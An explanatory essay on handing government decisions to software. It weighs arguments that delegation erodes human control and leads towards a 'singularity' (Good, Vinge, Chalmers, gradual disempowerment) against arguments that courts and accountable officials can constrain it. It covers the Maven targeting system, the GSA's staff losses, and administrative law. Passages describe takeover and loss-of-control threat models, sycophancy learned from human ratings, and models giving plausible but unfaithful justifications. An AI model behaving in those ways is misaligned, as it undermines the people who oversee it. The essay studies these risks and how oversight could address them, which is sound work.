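# Handing government to machines: the fear of losing human control, and the case for oversight by courts and officials

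## What it means to hand government to machines

Automated government is the use of software to make, or largely settle, decisions that carry the authority of the state. Tax offices, welfare agencies, border forces and police departments all do this to some extent. Stanford University researchers found that 45% of the US federal agencies they examined had tried artificial intelligence (AI) or related tools by 2020. Some governments now want to go much further. The United Arab Emirates plans to run half of its federal operations on agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other systems without approval at each step. Critics fear that such moves take control of the state away from humans and push society towards a "singularity". Defenders answer that courts and responsible officials can control software roughly as they control human bureaucracies. The two sides can easily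 misunderstand each other, because "handing government to machines" covers anything from software that lists suspicious tax returns to a weapon that picks its own targets.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a person, body or machine the power to decide on behalf of whoever holds the authority. States have always done this. For example, a clerk reads pension claims in a minister's name, under rules the minister approved. Software can take over a small or large part of the clerk's job.

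In the mildest arrangement, software advises an official. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a program called ATLAS over more than 16.5 million records of naturalized citizens, and it flagged about 124,000 of them for possible fraud or security concerns. Immigration officers then reviewed the flagged files by hand, aiming to revoke some of these people's citizenship. ATLAS only advised the officers, but it had considerable influence because it largely determined which files they opened.

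A government hands over more control when software makes the decisions and an official can intervene. At many airports, for example, gates compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph and then open or stay shut. An officer watches a row of gates and can wave someone through or call someone back, but nobody approves each crossing.

A government hands over more when software decides and acts alone. Suppose a welfare agency's system has no record of a claimant's monthly form, so it stops the payment and sends a letter. No official sees the file unless the claimant complains, and by then the rent may be overdue.

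People who design or regulate such systems often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve, or can change, a machine's output before it takes effect. An officer who approves two hundred recommendations a day without opening a file formally meets this requirement, but in effect leaves the decisions to the software. To know how much a government has delegated, one has to look at what its officials do with the output and how often they change it.

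### Which power the machine receives

The kind of authority the software exercises also matters. Most disputes so far concern software that applies existing rules to individuals, such as deciding whether a family qualifies for support or how many hours of care a patient gets. An error in these decisions can ruin a life, but somebody can at least check the result against the rule.

Making the rules is a larger power, since a bad rule affects everyone under it and a constitution may be the only standard to check it against. A parliament that let a model write and enact the tax code would have delegated this power. The use of force (arrest, detention, weapons) is different again, because a court cannot reverse a death the way it can order an agency to repay money. Police software that predicts where crimes will happen comes close to this power because its forecasts influence where officers patrol,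 though the officers still make the arrests.

A government can hand over one of these powers and keep another. It could let software settle every housing subsidy without human involvement and still keep all force in human hands. But applying a rule can also involve making one. Suppose a statute tells an agency to investigate "likely" fraud. Somebody has to turn "likely" into a number, such as the risk score above which the system opens an investigation, and whoever picks that number has made a rule. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, the legal scholar Christopher Markou (2026) argues more generally that automation moves official discretion rather than removing it. Officials' discretion shifts into the choice of input features and training data, the setting of thresholds, and the handling of exceptions. He adds that these choices are made where the public has little access, such as in procurement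 and dealings with vendors. If he is right, a government that believes it has handed over clerical work may also have handed over some law-making.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

The narrower meaning is the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that speeds itself up. In an early sketch of the idea, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its standard form. An "ultraintelligent" machine far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity.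 Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he called it the last invention that people need ever make only on condition that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out so that a sceptic can see what there is to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

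1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Good's reasoning supports the third step. Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

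Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double computing speed, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physical limits make that impossible, but Chalmers thinks that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range before reaching those limits.

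How quickly an intelligence explosion could unfold also depends on what the machines have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that needs AI to improve only software from loops that also need it to improve chip designs, or both chip designs and chip production. Delays are shortest for software and longest for new chip factories.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this prospect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that change would then become a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He argued that governments could not stop it, even if they all understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings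 such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers leaves the matter more open, listing active prevention among the possible defeaters.

The looser meaning is older than Vinge's essay. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and a coming point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. Popular accounts tend to join the two ideas. *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024), an explainer for IBM, describes self-improving AI followed by change so rapid that humans could not foresee, mitigate or halt it. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer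 on AI risk, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, an "event horizon" past which prediction fails, and the intelligence explosion.

Arguments about government mostly use "singularity" in the looser sense, to mean that people can no longer understand or steer human affairs because machines improve or act too fast for them to follow. Many ordinary programs could be enough to cause this, if each one settles matters faster than officials can examine them and feeds its results to the next. None of them would have to be cleverer than a person or design its successor, so a reader can reject Good's argument entirely and still fear this kind of singularity. Conversely, an intelligence explosion could begin in a private laboratory while every ministry still did its work on paper.

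### The legal singularity

Lawyers use the word "singularity" differently. Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar at the University of Toronto, coined the term "legal singularity" for a state of near-complete certainty about what the law requires. Much tax law consists of standards, broad tests that a judge applies after the event. US courts, for instance, disregard a transaction that has no economic substance apart from the tax it saves, and a taxpayer may find out only in court whether a deal passes. In *The Path of the Law*, Alarie (2016) expected systems of complex rules that people can query beforehand to replace such standards. Tax law would grow steadily more detailed until it and all other law were completely specified, and would then stay roughly in equilibrium.

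Alarie and Abdi Aidid extended the idea in a 2023 book. They describe an end state, which they call "functional completeness," in which practically any legal question has an instant and just answer. According to Markou, their evidence that this is feasible is a set of models that predict court rulings on economic substance with more than 90% accuracy.

Opponents mostly grant that courts are slow and expensive. Weber (2021), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, accepts that perfect predictability would make the legal system more efficient in a narrow sense but argues that it would undermine the rule of law. Markou goes further, arguing that law stays open to correction because it takes time, demands reasons and leaves room for interpretation, and that a system designed to remove these features is no longer law. Drawing on Binns, he notes that a single new precedent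 can overrule the old ones, whereas a new data point only joins the others in a model's training set. High accuracy on past cases is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would handle a case that ought to change the rule.

The legal singularity is in one respect nearly the opposite of the singularity described by Vinge and von Neumann. It is meant to let people know in advance how the state will treat them, whereas theirs is a point past which nobody can know what comes next. A society could conceivably get both at once if its legal systems gave everyone a definite answer but no one could explain or amend those systems.

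### The worry and the reply

The worry is that people will lose influence over the state through many small replacements, without any machine seizing power, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Each delegation looks sensible by itself, because the software is faster or cheaper than the people it replaces. But officials who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them, and agencies come to depend on systems that they can no longer switch off. On this view, government eventually moves too fast or too obscurely for anyone to control, and more capable AI makes this happen sooner.

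Those who favour oversight by courts and officials reply that states have long acted through organisations too large for any one person to understand. Citizens learned to control those organisations by demanding reasons, appealing to officials who can change a result, and going to courts that can annul an unlawful decision. These controls apply to a decision whether a clerk or a program made it. They conclude that a government can delegate a great deal to software, as long as a person is accountable for its decisions and a judge can strike them down.

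### Earlier plans for government by computer

Both the hope and the fear predate modern AI. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Plans to put computers in charge of an economy followed within about a decade. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed an institute for information transmission at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, published an article in the journal *Communist* on a computer network that would process information for the whole economy and help control it. Plans for such a national network became known as OGAS. They alarmed Washington. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might manage entire industries by feedback control with "self-teaching computers". He feared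 that the plan would work and the Soviet economy would pull ahead, not that Soviet officials would lose command of it. The Soviet state never completed the network.

Chile got further with a smaller project. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government built Project Cybersyn, a system designed by the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help officials run the national economy. In 1972 the government used parts of it to keep goods moving during a strike by forty thousand truck drivers. Cybersyn supported decisions but left people to make them, so it counts as advice on the scale above.

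Later writing emphasizes the loss of human control. Vinge's essay repeats a grim joke by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. In his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, the sociologist A. Aneesh introduced the term "algocracy" for arrangements in which information technology limits human participation in public decisions. He distinguished it from markets, which coordinate people through prices, and from bureaucracy, which governs them through legal rules that officials apply. The distinction from bureaucracy gives some reason to doubt the reply that a program is one more kind of bureaucrat. A clerk who sees that a rule produces nonsense in a particular case can refuse to apply it or ask a superior, but when the rule is in the code, the software may offer no way to enter an exception.

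## The argument that delegation erodes human control and leads towards a singularity

Critics of automated government rarely spell out every link between a welfare office that runs on software and a singularity. Pieced together from several writers, the argument has five steps:

1. States adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster than officials, and because rival states adopt it.
2. Officials come to know the world mainly through what the software shows them.
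3. A state that needs fewer taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has less reason to heed them, and fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
4. The staff and skills that the state would need to take the work back disappear.
5. All this brings a singularity closer.

The first four steps concern institutions, and there is some evidence for each. The fifth depends heavily on what one means by "singularity".

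### Cost, speed and rivalry

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for states to hand work to AI. Software can process files around the clock and apply a new regulation almost at once, probably at a lower long-run cost than officials. A state that insists on human soldiers and planners may fall behind one that does not. And rulers may prefer software to officials because software that somebody controls takes no bribes, builds no power base and has no convictions that might lead it to disobey. The United Arab Emirates already plans to run half of its government on AI agents.

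The attraction of speed is clearest in war. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Image-recognition models find possible targets in the video and put a yellow box around each. An analyst checks the label, an algorithm ranks the weapons within reach, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. People used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving each detection by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people with Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

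An army that can do this has an advantage, so its rivals have a strong reason to copy it. This reasoning applies poorly to a housing office, because a state's security doesn't depend on processing rent subsidies faster than its neighbour. In welfare and licensing, the pressure to delegate comes mostly from budgets, which a parliament can change.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organizations can change, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

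The experience of the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, partly supports them. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, said that about 70% of its staff regularly used AI, a fast rise from around 15% in early 2025, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). But he said that this had automated only about 400,000 hours of work. If this is a yearly figure, it equals roughly 190 full-time jobs, in an agency with more than 8,000 employees. Two months earlier, in Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he had described the 400,000 hours as savings the agency had "identified", so it may not have achieved all of them. Although most of its staff use AI, the agency does not yet depend on it for much of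 its work.

Maven also moved slowly. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 and lost Google as a partner the next year after the company's employees protested. The deputy secretary of defense did not order that Maven become a permanent program with its own place in the budget until March 2026, according to CSIS.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that needs no sudden jump in what AI can do, so slow adoption does not refute the argument. It would, however, give governments years to notice what is going wrong and correct it, provided they can still see it.

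### Knowing the world through software

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, doubts that they can. He borrows Aneesh's word "algocracy" and argues that algorithms that collect, organize and pass on the data behind public decisions can limit both people's part in those decisions and their understanding of them. He says he does not mean machines seizing power to serve their own interests; an algocracy can be staffed entirely by humans.

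People often object that such systems secretly gather data about them, but Danaher thinks their opacity is at least as serious a problem. Publishing every record would not fix it. Suppose a model uses thousands of interacting factors to pick out suspicious tax returns. The inspector who receives the list can read all of it and still have no reasons to weigh against her own judgement.

Danaher models his argument on an argument about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund. That argument assumes that public decisions can be judged by how good their results are, such as whether there is more or less crime. Some people will know better than others how to get good results. If good results are what make a decision legitimate, those people should hold the power. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. If a program predicts reoffending better than judges do, anyone who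 cares only about results ought to let the program decide, even if nobody can understand how it reaches its predictions.

He thinks that process matters as well as results. A court that mistreated witnesses would lose legitimacy even if the mistreatment made its verdicts more accurate, and for the same reason it matters whether citizens can understand and contribute to the decisions that bind them. He therefore thinks it morally undesirable to resist useful systems but difficult to accommodate them without sacrificing human participation. This dilemma arises only where the software works well. The state can drop a system like Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money from many welfare recipients who did not owe it, and lose nothing of value.

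*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses three episodes from imperial China to explain how an official could lose control of decisions that she still signs. In each, the emperor kept the formal right to decide, but somebody else controlled the information he needed to exercise that right.

- Zhao Gao, chancellor under the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said that it was a deer, and the rest learned to be afraid of contradicting him. Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.
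- Tang emperors wanted their military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to hold some reports back and send others ahead. Today's counterpart is the search component that selects a few documents for a language model to read and leaves out the rest.
- The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. No single person could get through the paperwork, and the court came to rely on secretaries who attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could write his own reply instead, but in practice he approved theirs.

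The Ming arrangement is the closest to an office where an AI assistant writes the first draft. An official can approve a draft in a moment, but to reject it she has to return to the file and do the work that the software was supposed to save her. She also risks more blame by overruling the software, because the fault is hers alone if she is wrong, whereas she can blame the tool if she signs a bad draft. Niu calls the difference between what officials approve and what they can realistically check the "verification gap".

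Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an American lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. It shows how easily a fluent draft gets past a professional. But the other side's lawyers and the judge discovered the fake precedents when they looked for them and could not find them. A person who loses a housing subsidy seldom has anyone challenging the software on her behalf.

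Niu also compares countries statistically between 2016 and 2024. States with more administrative capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu reads this as a sign that capable bureaucracies handle failures internally, so voters never hear of them. But capable bureaucracies might also make fewer mistakes, and one cannot tell from a count of public incidents which explanation is right. Niu presents the comparison as a test of plausibility, and it should be treated only as that.

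Rulers have relied on intermediaries for more than two thousand years, as in the Chinese examples, and modern governments also rely on private contractors. Neither practice has ended human control of the state, so the argument must show why software is a worse intermediary than a secretary or a contractor. One reason may be that software is more uniform. A minister with a hundred clerks gets a hundred slightly different readings of the files, and some clerks will report the mistakes of others. If the same model drafts for all of them, one mistake can appear in every file and look like agreement. Kulveit and colleagues point to a deeper difference, that clerks and contractors are themselves members of the public.

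### A state that needs its people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep a state roughly in line with what they want both deliberately, as when they vote, and as a side effect of the state's need for them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, and soldiers and police to enforce its orders. Even a dictator must keep the security forces willing to obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence does more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

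Taxation is their main example. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings needs those citizens to be educated and productive, and it needs most of them to pay without being forced. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this dependence pushed states to extend schooling and political rights. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenues. Rulers there can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to bargain with everyone else. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's income, its government would be in a similar position.

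This mechanism has little to do with automated government. A welfare ministry that replaces its clerks with software spends less, but the state still gets its revenue from the same taxpayers. Its dependence on them would weaken only if AI replaced workers across the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. This part of the argument is therefore a forecast about the economy, and it could come true even if every ministry kept its human staff.

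It is also unclear how much of people's political influence comes from being useful. Norway had settled democratic institutions before it found oil, and it remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet parties in most democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would not tolerate their losing the vote. A government that needed none of these people would have much less to lose by rolling back everyone's rights. It is hard to judge whether laws and habits alone would then protect those rights, because there is no case to examine.

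The claim about refusing orders has more to do with delegation. Soldiers and police can decline to carry out an order, and rulers who expect refusals may never give it. If Maven lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000, a commander has to find only 20 who are willing. But five of those 20 could stop a quarter of the work by walking out. Maven also leaves people in other parts of the operation, such as pilots and ship crews, who could still refuse.

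The people who remain also have less time to object. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. It averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

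A strike on the first day of the war hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the building had once been part of a military complex. Old records can mislead a human planner as easily as a program, so the strike alone is weak evidence of how well Maven chooses targets. The public has little other evidence, since the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed in the war.

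The power to refuse can also move from soldiers to suppliers. Maven's language-model features ran on Anthropic's model Claude. In a contract dispute in 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. CSIS adds that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A supplier can therefore refuse a government with considerable effect, but the government can look for another supplier much more easily than it can replace a whole army that will not obey.

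### Losing the staff who could take the work back

A government that regrets automating a service can switch the software off only if people can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's ability to do it to decline even before the machines take over, through what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect a task to be automated, employers stop training for it and young people stop choosing it as a career. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to automate. A pensions office, for example, might give the simple claims to software and so stop hiring juniors. Fifteen years later, it would have nobody who had learned to judge hard claims by working on simple ones.

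The GSA has lost so many staff that some of the effects are visible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that the GSA's workforce fell 36.8%, from 13,391 employees in December 2024 to 8,467 in January 2026. During that period 5,180 people left and the GSA hired 232.

These cuts followed orders from President Trump to shrink the federal workforce and were not caused by AI. The agency's automation could not have filled the gap, since 400,000 automated hours are only about 4% of the roughly 10 million hours a year that the 4,924 lost jobs represent. Lynch told Washington Technology that the aim was not to replace people, but that the savings helped with "some of the workforce challenges we've had". This suggests that the agency now turns to automation partly because it has already lost the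 staff. If so, the cuts help to bring about the predicted dependence on automation, although the argument is that automation drives out staff, not that losing staff leads to automation.

The GSA kept its automation while losing people it needed to make it safe. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that the agency cut staff widely before it had a workable plan for reorganizing. On one construction project the entire government team left, and the contractor had to turn to the inspector general's auditors because it had no contact details for any replacements. The agency's IT office lost 40% of its people. In 2024 the inspector general had told the GSA to strengthen the security of its robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks. The GSA later asked for an extra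 year to finish the fixes, partly because key staff had left.

The GSA has since tried to reverse its staff cuts, which supports those who think that governments can undo such changes. In autumn 2025 its Public Buildings Service, which had shed 45% of its workforce, offered 400 laid-off employees their jobs back, and in April 2026 it set out to hire another 400 people within six months, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). The broadcaster PBS reported that the Internal Revenue Service also let some employees who had accepted a resignation offer stay, and that the Labor Department brought back some who had taken buyouts.

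An agency can hire new staff faster than it can replace the knowledge of those who left. One GSA employee told Government Executive that recovery from the "brain drain" would take a decade, and a former colleague said he would not return to federal employment under the current administration. These are only two people's opinions, but they suggest a limit to how far an agency can reverse the loss of its staff. The GSA could ask its former employees back because they had left only months before and still knew the job. An agency that had let software do the same work for twenty years would have no such people to ask. To withdraw the software, it would have to train a new workforce from old manuals, probably while claims piled up.

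### Does automated government lead to a singularity?

A country could automate all its benefits offices without bringing an intelligence explosion, the narrow kind of singularity, any closer. Such an explosion would begin in the laboratories that build AI, and software that calculates housing subsidies does not design anything.

Companies have already automated part of the work that such an explosion would require. CSIS notes that many technology companies say AI coding agents, overseen by human engineers, now do most of their software development. These are the companies' own accounts, and writing code is only one part of designing a better AI system.

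AI would have to do nearly all of a laboratory's research to speed it up greatly. Suppose that AI did a quarter of the research and that this quarter took up no human time. People would still have to do the other 75%, so the same staff could get through 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as much research as before. If AI did 90%, the factor would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100. The large gains therefore depend on automating even the hardest parts, and a shortage of computing power could slow the research before then. But because the gains come so late, progress could look modest for a long time and then speed up sharply.

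Automated government could still affect this process indirectly in three main ways. First, dependence on AI could make governments unwilling to pause its development. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models in its classified systems. If replacing one supplier is this difficult, a government would be reluctant to give up all of them.

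But this does not show that pausing research would be harmful, because agencies could keep using the systems they have even if every laboratory stopped training new models. Dependence would make a pause do harm only where governments need constant improvements, as they might when defending networks against attackers whose tools keep getting better, or where a supplier would fail without new products to sell. Dependence on existing systems mainly supports the argument for the looser kind of singularity, in which people cannot steer events because they cannot withdraw the machines.

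Automation could also leave states unable to regulate AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI becomes harder to withdraw as it spreads through government, and that part of it is already moving beyond the law's reach. Courts decide whether a person or company acted legally. An autonomous system is neither, and the threat of punishment does not influence it. Veitch concludes that the law cannot classify what such a system does, let alone restrain it, and he thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies.

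This goes too far as a description of present governments. The agency that runs a program and the company that sold it are both legal bodies, and a court can order either of them to stop. The argument that courts and accountable officials can constrain automated government starts from this fact. Veitch's more practical points are more convincing. He draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that technology companies can move across borders more easily than regulators can follow, and that governments which buy surveillance tools from these companies have their own reasons to keep the details secret. A state also needs people who understand the technology it regulates. The GSA's technology unit entered the 2026 fiscal year with 67% fewer staff, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General. The unit does not supervise AI laboratories, and politicians, not software,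 caused its losses, but the example shows how quickly a government can lose technical staff.

A state without that expertise would be more exposed to both kinds of singularity. Chalmers allows that active prevention might stop an intelligence explosion, but a government that cannot tell what a laboratory is doing is poorly placed to prevent one. It would also struggle to understand the systems in its own offices.

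Finally, states may fund the AI race. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of more than $1 billion, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, according to CSIS. Most of this buys software for a particular military purpose, and it is unclear how much of it funds research on more capable models. Civilian purchasing may contribute even less. The GSA has negotiated discounts from twenty technology firms, which give up revenue to gain a very large customer. Nextgov reports that the resulting AI services are available to almost 3.4 million government users.

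Rivalry between governments matters more than the money. Vinge argued that governments could not stop automation because each feared that another would get there first, and Maven gives them a concrete advantage to fear. A government that has made AI central to its military has reason to want its laboratories to go faster and to exempt them from rules that might slow them down. This is the most direct way that delegation by the state could contribute to an intelligence explosion, but it involves armies and intelligence services and gives little reason to worry about a computer that assesses pensions.

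The argument reaches the looser sense of "singularity" more directly. If an agency's officials know only what the software shows them, and nobody is left who could do the work without it, people have already lost the ability to steer that agency. One such agency is a serious failure of government but hardly a singularity, because a parliament, a court or the voters could still step in. The argument holds only if the failure spreads until no institution is left that could correct the others.

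Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of human control could spread, because attempts to protect people in one part of society can weaken them in another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from a tax on AI companies, people would keep their incomes but depend on the state, which would no longer need their work. A government that gains the power to protect citizens from manipulation by AI also gains power over what they read. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits to it, much as tobacco companies lobbied against regulation for decades.

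These are reasons one institution might fail to correct another, but they do not establish that it must. At the GSA, correction is still possible. GAO recommended that the Public Buildings Service analyse which skills it now lacks and consult its staff and tenant agencies about the reorganization. The GSA agreed, and its new managers had already begun to hire. But GAO's auditors could interview officials who remembered how the agency had worked before the cuts, and auditors of an agency that had automated its work long ago might find no such officials.

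## The argument that courts and accountable officials can constrain automated government

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies whose work they cannot fully follow. The US Congress, for example, leaves much of drug safety and air pollution to agencies because its members lack the time and expertise to regulate them in detail. But an agency knows more about its subject than the politicians and judges who oversee it, and it may drift from the purpose for which Congress created it, perhaps because the industry it regulates has won it over. Critics of AI in government worry about the same two problems. Those who think the state can control AI therefore look to administrative law, the rules by which legislatures and courts keep agencies in check.

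### Delegating to AI as Congress delegates to agencies

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what this body of law implies for AI. He writes mainly about using AI to govern AI, in companies as well as in states. But he reasons from how courts and legislatures control agencies, so most of his argument also applies to a tax office.

Caputo starts with limits on what a legislature may delegate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and on "major questions" it must say extremely explicitly that it is delegating. By analogy, a city could let a model choose which restaurants to inspect so as to find the most hygiene violations, but it could not tell the model to "improve public health" and let it decide how. He suggests that humans should design some things themselves, or closely direct any AI that designs them. His examples are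 the thresholds at which a risk counts as critical and the military's use of autonomous AI.

bford.info's *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the text of a conference address, offers a simpler limit. Computer scientists often separate a system's policy, meaning what it should do, from the mechanism that carries the policy out. On this proposal, governments could cautiously use machine learning in low-level mechanisms but never to set policy. The difficulty, as Markou's point about official discretion implies, is that a setting such as a fraud-risk threshold looks like mechanism but is also policy.

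Caputo's most useful lesson is that people can oversee decisions on subjects they don't understand. A judge who has no idea whether an agency chose the right limit for a pollutant can still check whether it gave reasons and considered all the evidence. American courts also insist that these be the agency's true reasons, not a plausible justification it thought of afterwards. Caputo would require reasons from AI systems as well. He thinks people might eventually be able to verify a model's reasons better than an official's, by studying its internal workings or the reasoning it writes out before answering.

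A language model's explanation of a decision would have to be verified, because the model can write a plausible justification for almost any result, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that result. An unchecked explanation is no better than a reason the agency came up with after deciding. Software is easier to test than a clerk in one respect, because if the agency has kept the program and the data, an auditor can rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the claimant's address, and see whether the result changes.

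Caputo also wants the public to take part. US agencies generally have to announce a proposed rule and consider the comments they receive, which often contain local knowledge that the agencies lack. An AI that helps make rules should have to address such comments too.

Caputo illustrates how he would divide the work with the example of an AI company deciding how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. Under clear guidance, an AI could do the technical research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Caputo calls these ideas preliminary, and the law he borrows from is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. According to Caputo, the Court's reason was that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

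### What software does to notice and hearings

Caputo builds on older work about agencies that use software themselves. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr take the more optimistic view in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), arguing that US law can accommodate machine decisions. The rule about intelligible principles makes this plausible. Nobody can train a model to make predictions without specifying what it should predict, so software may come with a more exact goal than most statutes give an agency. But an exact goal can still be a bad one. A model built only to minimise overpayments can meet that goal by rejecting valid claims.

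Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), is much more worried. She starts from a distinction the Supreme Court drew in two tax cases. In 1908 it held that people facing a special city tax were entitled to a hearing, because the city had set the tax according to their individual circumstances. In 1915 it held that nobody was entitled to a hearing about a tax increase that applied to everyone, since so many people could not each have a direct say. The law therefore gives people notice and a hearing when an official singles them out, and a public rulemaking process when a general rule affects them.

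Citron argues that automated systems both make rules and decide individual cases, without following the procedures for either. Programmers who translate a benefits rule into code routinely change its substance, as happened in Colorado's benefits system. The system then applies the altered rule to thousands of cases, although no official proposed it and the public could not comment on it. Agencies may also start to prefer rules that are easy to code. In Massachusetts, according to a legal-aid worker whom Citron cites, computer specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

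Hearings do not reliably catch the mistakes of automated systems. Some people never get a hearing. Citron describes people whom computers wrongly identified as owing child support, and who lost in court by default because nobody had notified them. Those who do get a hearing may face an officer who presumes that the computer is right. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so people had little evidence to prove the officer wrong.

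An expert could explain the system's mistake, but the claimant is unlikely to get one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing its benefits against its cost. Suppose it would cost $50,000 to find out why a program wrongly cut a $2,000 benefit. The hearing officer refuses to provide an expert because the cost is 25 times the amount at stake. If the same fault has affected 1,000 people, the expert's work would protect $2 million, but the officer in each hearing considers only $2,000. Citron proposes supplementing hearings with an "inquisitorial" form of quality control, in which someone investigates the system itself instead of waiting for claimants to prove its errors one at a time.

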